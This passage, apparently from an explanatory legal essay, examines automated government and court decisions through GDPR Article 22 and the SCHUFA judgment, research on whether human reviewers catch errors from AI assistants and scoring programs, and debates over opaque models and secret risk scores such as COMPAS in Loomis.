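- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for sensitive data, including health data. An automated decision can use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the person must have safeguards in either case. Most of what Mrs Reed's form records is about her health, so a European agency would probably need a law of that kind, because it could hardly rely on the consent of somebody who would otherwise go without care.

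Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for accuracy, so a lender can't avoid it by proving that its program makes fewer mistakes than its staff, though under the GDPR's preamble automated systems should also use sound statistics and keep errors low. But Article 22 doesn't guarantee that a human will decide every important case, because a legislature can authorize automated decisions.

### The SCHUFA judgment

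An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. It assumes each person will behave as others with similar characteristics have, the kind of reasoning that worries people who want room for individual judgment.

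A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

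The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to give OQ the further information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the bank generally wouldn't have that information.

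Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee routinely adopts the score. In 2018, European data protection authorities issued similar guidance on decisions made within a single organization, which requires the person reviewing the output to have the authority and competence to change it. If Mrs Reed's caseworkers nearly always keep the program's figure, that figure would probably count as the decision, regardless of who signs the letter.

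The judgment leaves open how much reliance is too much. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it, so a lender that gave the same score less influence might get a different answer. Counting refusals won't always show how much a lender relied on the score. Suppose a loan officer refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. She may have simply followed the score in those 97 cases, or she may have studied every file and agreed with an accurate score 97 times. The more accurate the score is, the harder it becomes to tell a careful officer from a careless one. Evidence that she asked applicants for more information, or considered facts missing from the score, would help the bank more than the three loans she approved.

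The SCHUFA judgment has consequences for deference, although it did not address how much weight a judge should give a machine's output. An agency that asks a court to respect its caseworker's judgment should have to show that the caseworker exercised judgment. The CJEU also rejected SCHUFA's argument that the German court shouldn't review the content of the Hessian regulator's decision because the regulator had discretion over how to handle complaints. It ruled that such decisions are open to full judicial review.

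### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then automate its refusals with less legal risk. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, likewise complained that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

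National governments seem to have been less keen on the change. The first compromise draft in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

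The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament's members agree on theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the EU adopts an amendment, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

### Huq's criticism

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, the chance to take part, the need for reasons and individual treatment. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which broadly means that people could go to court to make a machine meet proper standards on fairness, privacy and discrimination.

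His argument is strongest when the human alternative is bad. In the Social Security office whose judges varied so widely, a human judge decided every claim, but the result could depend heavily on which judge the claimant got.

Requiring a human decision-maker can also harm people who never asked for one. Suppose a program gets 5% of 20,000 claims for care wrong and officials get 10% wrong. Having officials decide every claim would produce 1,000 more wrong decisions, and it would be hard to justify those errors to the people who lost care by appealing to their dignity.

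A right to human intervention on request, like the one in Article 22, would add far fewer errors. If 2,000 people asked for an official and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 100 more wrong decisions. The total might even fall, since people are more likely to ask when the program has got their case wrong. But hardly anyone will ask an official to correct an award that is too generous, and some of the people who most need help will never ask.

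Huq's alternative doesn't fully answer Stone and Mittelstadt, because a well-calibrated machine can still belong to someone who has no authority to decide. But Stone and Mittelstadt don't show that only humans can have that authority. A legislature that accepted both arguments could authorize the machine and require the agency to keep it well calibrated.

### Empathy without a human decision

Coglianese is confident in automation but worries that an automated state could lack empathy. The *Mathews v. Eldridge* test won't prevent this, since it gives almost no weight to listening or concern. He still opposes a right to a human decision, because it would preserve all the faults of human decision-makers for the sake of empathy alone. He proposes that courts consider a right to human empathy, and ask which interests are important enough to require an agency to offer human contact and help alongside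 its automated process.

He thinks automation could free officials to do this. According to one study he cites, American federal employees spend only 2% of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with customers and others outside their agencies. If a program did their paperwork, the nurses could spend more time with Mrs Reed and others in difficult situations.

That depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. Arkansas automated its home-care assessments hoping to save money, and an agency with that aim may employ fewer nurses.

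Sympathy without the power to help could also make things worse. Coglianese relies partly on research showing that people are more likely to see a result as legitimate when officials treat them well. Stone and Mittelstadt would call this evidence about whether the public believes the power is justified, which can differ from whether it is. A kind official who can't change the figure might persuade Mrs Reed to accept 25 hours when the law entitles her to 35. The official would do more good with the authority to correct her form, or at least to stop the cut while somebody checked it.

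### Weight and finality

All three arguments are compatible with giving a machine's output some weight. An official whom the legislature has chosen can treat the program's figure as evidence, as she would a doctor's letter. She can answer for relying on it if she knows its record with similar claimants and is willing to hear why Mrs Reed is different. She can also start from 25 hours and depart from it. The three arguments are against letting the output settle the matter before anyone has considered the person's case.

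In practice, it is hard to give a program's output great weight without making it final. A reviewer who knows only that the program is right more often than she is does best by always agreeing with it. But if she always agrees, the program's output is the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. An agency can avoid this by giving her information the program lacks, such as what she learns from visiting the claimant, and enough time to use it. Otherwise, she will either approve whatever the program decides or make more mistakes by overruling it.

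The view also changes what a court should do when nobody has properly decided. Under the forfeiture argument, the judge withholds deference and works out the hours from the evidence. If the statute gives the decision to an official who never made it, the argument about office suggests that the judge should cancel the cut and send the case back, even if 25 hours looks right. Otherwise the judge would be taking a power that the legislature gave to somebody else. The official might then read the file, telephone Mrs Reed and settle on 25 again. That would be enough under this argument, though she could reasonably feel she had gained very little.

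## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

An official who reviews Mrs Reed's 25 hours protects her only if the official would notice that the figure was wrong. A court that presumes a program was right relies on people to find the exceptions, and legislators who require a human decision assume that the person will sometimes disagree with the program. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's errors. Some reviewers accepted most of the errors, while others, working with the machine, did better than either a person or the machine alone.

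### The errors reviewers make

Much of the research goes back to a flight simulator experiment in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). It compared students who had a computer to monitor the aircraft and recommend actions with students who had only the instruments. Half of the 80 volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was usually right, but the instruments were always right and anyone could read them.

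When the computer failed to report an event, the students who relied on it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without a computer. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

A reviewer makes an omission error by missing something the system did not flag, and a commission error by following a wrong output. Mrs Reed's caseworker makes a commission error by keeping the program's figure when a doctor's letter in the file says she can't get out of bed alone. Suppose the program is also meant to pick out claimants who need a home visit. If it passes over Mrs Reed and nobody visits her, that is an omission error. Omission errors are harder for a court to deal with, because a claimant can dispute a wrong figure but may never learn that the program should have flagged her.

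Reviewers can also reject good advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls algorithmic aversion. In the earlier example of a system that was right in 90 of 100 cases, a reviewer who overrides the system too readily can add more errors than they remove.

### Language models in courts and clinics

The closest test of review in a court comes from Los Angeles. Debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them, ask the main trial court there for as many as 30,000 default judgments a year. A plaintiff can get a default judgment when the defendant never responds, and only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. The court's lawyers must check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend about four minutes on each one.

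In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first measured how well a court reviews requests for default judgment without AI. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had a major defect, such as an expired time limit, that should have prevented judgment. In a separate count, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a major defect, and the court rejected none of the six on those grounds.

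Lack of time probably explains much of this. The researchers' assistants took about 14 minutes per case. Ten more minutes on each of 30,000 requests would add 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time lawyers.

The researchers then trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group had an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1. It recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages in the court file it relied on. The students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took a quarter less time.

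An average like this can hide who benefits. The counts below are calculated from the rates Worledge and colleagues published for three of the seven requirements, with 204 reviews in each group.

| What students checked | Real defects | Defects missed, without and with the assistant | False alarms, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 and 7 | 25 and 9 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 and 2 | 26 and 9 |
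| Whether the request exceeded the original claim | 18 | 7 and 1 | 13 and 18 |

On the debtor's address, accuracy rose from 85% to 92% even though students missed one more defect. All of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which mainly helps the debt buyer. On the size of the request, accuracy hardly changed, but students missed one defect instead of seven, which helps people who would otherwise have owed too much. There were few defects, so a repeat of the study could easily give a different pattern. Still, a court that wants to know whether review protects defendants should ask for the number of missed defects as well as the overall accuracy.

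Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students working alone had judged correctly, but this hurt their scores less than good recommendations helped. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant scored slightly higher than the assistant alone, although Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was more than chance. The students had more than twice as much time as the court's lawyers have, and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use.

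A much larger trial took place in Pakistan, where researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. The first got the assistant and training on how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

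The trial did not test whether judges noticed JudgeGPT's mistakes. A steady appeal rate is somewhat reassuring, but litigants have less reason to appeal if they don't know that the judge relied on a bad answer. More relevantly, the specific training led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions. Judges can check a summary against a document they already have, while checking a legal answer may mean doing the research again.

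There is less evidence from benefits offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food assistance, cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A caseworker who needs the chatbot's help may not be able to tell whether its answer is accurate.

Medical researchers have tested this more directly by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with serious errors planted in it. The doctors with the flawed advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

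The gap shows that 20 hours of training on AI did not protect the doctors from ChatGPT's errors, even though they were free not to consult it. It doesn't show exactly how much harm the bad advice did, because no group worked without ChatGPT and some of the difference may come from how much the good advice helped.

### Judges who signed AI errors

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors from AI tools. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion that attributed invented quotations to real cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in schools. His order named people who weren't parties to the case.

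Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation and published their replies in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their chambers finished the usual checks. If so, these cases show that a required review can fail to happen and that nobody outside the chambers can tell this from the signature. They are not evidence that a judge read an AI draft carefully and missed the errors.

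In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court set aside an order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that didn't exist. One side's lawyer had prepared it, apparently with AI, and the trial judge had signed it.

In all three cases, the opposing party pointed out the errors. Lawyers on the losing side have good reason to look up every citation, which makes them better reviewers than a busy judge with a convincing draft. But the debtors in Los Angeles rarely respond, so there is usually no opponent to look for errors, and Mrs Reed might not have a lawyer either.

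These incidents don't show how often judges miss AI errors. Suttle's *Judge Dread?* mentions a database of 1,598 cases in which lawyers or people without lawyers submitted AI-drafted documents with invented sources. The database counts only errors that somebody noticed, and nearly all of them were made by the parties, not by judges. To calculate a rate, we would also need the number of documents that AI helped to write and the number of errors that everyone missed. In a survey of 112 federal judges described by PYMNTS, 30% named legal research as their main use of AI. This suggests that the two withdrawn orders came from a fairly common practice, but it doesn't show how risky the practice is.

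### Radiologists and wrong ratings

In a laboratory experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this design.

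| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good suggestions the three groups were almost equally accurate, so an observer would have thought the beginners were as safe as the experts. A clear difference appeared only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the ratings wrong. The first column shows accuracy with good suggestions, which may have been higher than the radiologists would have achieved alone. If so, the fall in accuracy overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions.

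People don't always follow a machine's suggestion blindly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing an AI output. Some said the system had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the system. A reviewer can thus become more confident in an answer without looking at the scan again, which matters when a witness tells a court how confident she was.

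### Officials who follow advice selectively

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reached a different result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants heard that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers defined automation bias as following the algorithm more than the expert, and they found no sign of it in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in the other two.

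The Dutch experiments are consistent with the radiology result. Someone who accepts bad advice equally from machines and experts would show no automation bias in those experiments, but would still fail to catch the machine's errors. The experiments are, however, evidence against the idea that officials defer to software merely because it is software.

The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more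 careful about discrimination, which is plausible, though the experiment couldn't confirm it.

Selective adherence makes override rates an unreliable measure of whether review is working. If caseworkers raise hours only for claimants they like, their agency could report that they change a healthy-sounding 15% of the program's figures, even though the people who most need protection may get none.

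### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

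On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, while adding AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
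|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

This finding is a problem for human oversight because agencies have the most reason to automate when the program is better than their staff, and those are the cases in which staff are likely to make its results worse. The students in Los Angeles are an encouraging exception. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, yet the students who worked with it didn't make its results worse. The average also comes from experiments more than three years old, mostly with simpler systems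 than today's language models.

### Overrides outside the laboratory

In field studies, reviewers have real information and their decisions have real consequences. Most bail judges, as noted earlier, did worse when they overrode an algorithm, though about one in ten did better. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts from a person's age, charge and criminal record whether they will miss court or be arrested again. The judge saw the score in some of the 1,891 cases and not in others. The researchers reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that showing the judge the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterward.

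Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide. So a judge who largely disregarded the score was not making a mistake. In the other study, the algorithm outperformed most of the bail judges, so their overrides usually did harm. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without measuring how accurate both the reviewer and the system are.

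The best evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each case from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the program some wrong inputs, so it displayed wrong scores without the staff knowing. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with those a working program would have given. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

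The study doesn't show that staff made the right decision about each child, because a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. But staff clearly weren't just following the score. They had spoken to the caller and could search the family's records themselves.

In ordinary medical practice, doctors have been somewhere in between. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. These doctors did much better than the radiologists in the laboratory, perhaps because they had the patient in front of them.

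### Why the results differ

Independent evidence probably matters most for catching a machine's errors. The Allegheny staff had heard the caller, while the radiologists had only the scan on which the AI had supposedly based its rating. If Mrs Reed's caseworker sees only the mistaken form that the program used, a ten-minute telephone call would help more than an extra hour with the form.

Some evidence is also easier to use. The students in Los Angeles could compare each recommendation with a quotation from the file, which took less time than finding the passage themselves. When checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, reviewers are strongly tempted to skip the check, and an agency that automated to save money has a reason to let them.

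Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, as the experienced radiologists showed. The reviewer's expertise also has to be in the task itself. A doctor who has completed a course on AI knows that chatbots make things up, but she can't tell from that whether a patient has pneumonia or a clot in the lung.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in images made to resemble baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewing a program's output works the same way, laboratory studies in which 30% of the suggestions are wrong may make reviewers look more alert than they would be with a system that is rarely wrong.

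Suppose a benefits program improves from 90% accuracy to 99%, and caseworkers, seeing fewer errors, go from catching 60% of them to catching 30%. Out of 1,000 claimants, the number left with a wrong figure falls from 40 to 7, so claimants are much better off. But the caseworkers now correct only 3 errors per 1,000 files instead of 60. If the agency still describes their review as a major safeguard, it is crediting them with accuracy that comes from the program.

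The extra work of disagreeing is the easiest cause for an agency to change. If keeping the program's figure takes one click and changing it takes a two-page form and a supervisor's signature, a caseworker with 40 files to finish will change only the figures she feels sure are wrong. Fear of liability can also discourage doctors from disagreeing, as the experiments with potential jurors suggested. The Allegheny staff show that people will sometimes do the extra work, but an agency shouldn't rely on that.

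### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made only by an algorithm, some told officials they could disagree with it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them depend on people to catch an algorithm's errors and correct its biases, and that research mostly shows people can't do this.

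Green argues that the rules are worse than useless because they make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency whose program is inaccurate or unfair can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks every result, instead of showing that the program is fit for use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who probably had neither the time nor the information to prevent it.

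Many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when officials had been involved, which fits this account fairly well. An official's name on a finding would have made it look more trustworthy than it was.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

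His claim about what people can do is too broad if read as a general law. The Allegheny staff noticed wrong scores, and the Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But both results support his proposal, because researchers learned that these reviewers were useful by measuring their performance. The European requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias does not include such measurement.

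His proposal could also lead an agency to keep an old process that is worse. The agency would have to prove that its oversight works before it starts using an automated system, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the nurses it already employs. It would be fairer to test the old process too.

### Which remedies work

Agencies usually turn first to training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tested training specifically about automation bias in another simulator study. It made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss events the computer hadn't reported. This is probably because a trained reviewer knows to question a recommendation in front of her, but nothing prompts her to look for events the computer has missed.

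In the same study, crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. An agency that requires a second person to sign off may therefore gain nothing, particularly if each person assumes the other has checked.

When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator, telling some of them that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A caseworker who testifies that she checked Mrs Reed's file before keeping the figure could likewise be sincere but wrong, so a judge should prefer a record made at the time.

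*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't help much because it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which fluent explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and designed their assistant to quote the court file instead. Their experiment compared the assistant with no assistance, so it can't isolate the effect of the quotations. But a reviewer can at least check a quotation, whereas an explanation can sound convincing and have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

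A more demanding remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made a guess and then saw a language model's. They moved toward the model's answer, but less strongly when it was wrong, which suggests they kept some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who also saw arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong than people who saw only its guess, but they were no more accurate overall. Those who saw only the guess were right 69% of the time, less often than the model alone.

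Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. But people liked them least, and they mainly helped participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems. An agency that introduced such a design would have to expect complaints from its staff and check that they weren't entering random answers to move on.

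Recording a judgment first is useful to a court even if it doesn't make the final decision more accurate. If a nurse visits Mrs Reed and writes down 34 hours before the program shows 25, the judge can see the disagreement and ask how the agency resolved it. And if nurses agree with the program in 90% of cases without having seen its figure, their agreement is much better evidence than a signature under the program's figure. But this requires a full assessment by a nurse, which is the expense the agency wanted to avoid. The agency could limit the cost by requiring an assessment only for a random sample of claims and for every large cut.

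The agency can also measure its reviewers by planting errors. Airports test security staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could put 50 wrong figures among its caseworkers' files each month, with evidence of the mistake in each file, and correct any that caseworkers missed before a letter went out. To measure omission errors, it would have to include cases in which the program wrongly failed to flag someone. It should also count how often caseworkers changed figures that were right. If caseworkers missed 40 of the 50 planted errors, the agency could hardly tell a judge that the signature on Mrs Reed's letter meant that somebody had checked it.

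## Whether testing can make up for opacity

An agency can test its program, as it can test its caseworkers, without anyone explaining how the program works. If the results are good, the agency may ask the judge to accept Mrs Reed's 25 hours even though nobody can explain why the program produced that number. The judge's decision should depend partly on the reason nobody can explain it.

### Three sources of opacity

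In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical skill and the way machine-learning models work. Each cause needs a different remedy.

If a vendor knows how its program works but keeps that secret, a court can order the vendor to disclose it to the other side's expert. The court can also issue a protective order and punish anyone who leaks the secret. Testing is a poor substitute for disclosure in these cases, because the explanation already exists. The Post Office's prosecutions went so badly wrong partly because Fujitsu's records of known errors stayed out of court.

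Disclosure alone won't help a judge who lacks the skill to read code. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a secret risk score, quoted another judge's remark that most judges are generalists who increasingly face complexities they struggle to understand. She wanted courts to accept more briefs from outsiders. Her colleagues had refused to let the score's developer file one, even though only the developer knew how the score worked. A court can also appoint its own expert or make the agency explain the program in plain language.

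A learned model may combine millions of numbers that no programmer chose. Even if the vendor disclosed all of them, its own engineers couldn't explain why Mrs Reed got 25 hours. Testing is most useful for this kind of opacity, though the agency could also use a simpler model. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are often just as accurate for decisions like these. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and past offenses to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

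A vendor that wants to keep its program secret has an incentive to claim that the program is too complex to explain, since that sounds better in court than a refusal. A judge should therefore find out whether the program is too complex to explain before accepting test results in place of an explanation.

### The case for relying on tests

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and they had good grounds for believing that it did. Reliabilism, a theory in philosophy, generalizes this by holding that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process.

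Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. A scientist can still be justified in believing its results, on four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the software does its mathematics correctly and that the results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether different models or assumptions lead to the same result;
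- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgment of experts who build and use the software.

Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They doubt that transparency solves the problem, because if a second program explains the output of the first, somebody has to decide whether to trust the second program.

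Durán's reliabilism requires more than a good test score. Verification usually means that somebody has examined the code, and a history of failures is useful only if the vendor discloses it. Durán defends software that people have examined as far as they can and still can't fully explain, so a vendor that publishes an accuracy rate but keeps its code and error log secret can't rely on this argument.

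Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Even if a doctor may be justified in believing a program's diagnosis, the patient's wishes and other considerations still affect what the doctor should do. Similarly, a judge might believe that 25 hours is probably right and still conclude that the agency hasn't lawfully justified the cut.

### What critics say testing leaves out

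Critics of opaque systems say a court must do two things besides reach the right answer, the first of which is to let the losing side argue. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, count satisfactory explanations among the requirements of the rule of law, partly because people need them to challenge decisions. If Mrs Reed doesn't know that the program cut her hours because she gets out of bed unaided, she may spend her hearing describing her trouble with cooking.

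A court also has to check that the agency considered only lawful factors. Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* that an agency using an opaque model can't know which factors affected the model's output, so it can't tell whether it relied on one that Congress excluded. He adds that vendors' licenses often keep the training data secret as well.

An accuracy test can miss this problem. Suppose women in a state have received fewer hours of care than men with the same needs, and the agency tests its model against past awards. A model that gives women fewer hours will match those awards better than one that treats both sexes alike. Even if the benchmark is fair, a model might gain some accuracy by using a factor the law forbids.

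A reliabilist can reply that the agency should test for this too, for example by changing "female" to "male" on 10,000 old forms and checking whether the hours change. This would detect a model that uses the recorded sex directly, but not one that infers sex from a history of pregnancy or the type of pension, and there may be many such clues.

Salem recognizes that officials can also hide their real reasons, and that courts respond by policing procedure instead. He thinks courts accept this with people because they have no choice, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. He also notes that officials swear oaths and have whistleblower protections. These are fair distinctions, but they don't show that officials' stated reasons are a better guide to their real ones than a model's tests are to its behavior. If the alternative is an office where the result depends on which official gets the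 file, refusing the model also has a drawback.

### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

The best-known American ruling on a secret score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation.

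Loomis received his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him. He could correct those answers. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, did not disclose how the program weighed the answers and turned them into scores. As a result, Loomis and the state disagreed in court about how COMPAS used his sex.

The court held that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Every report that includes a score must warn, among other things, that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had other reasons for it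 and, in the court's view, had given the score "little or no weight".

Even with these warnings, a judge doesn't know how to use a score of 8 out of 10. A judge who learns that COMPAS is untested in Wisconsin still can't tell whether the score is too high, too low or about right. A local validation study would have shown this, and since the court was letting Northpointe keep its method secret, it could have required one before allowing the scores.

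The trial judge said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings. But the scores rested largely on criminal history, which he had already considered. Two assessments of the same record can easily agree, so the score supported his findings less than it seemed to.

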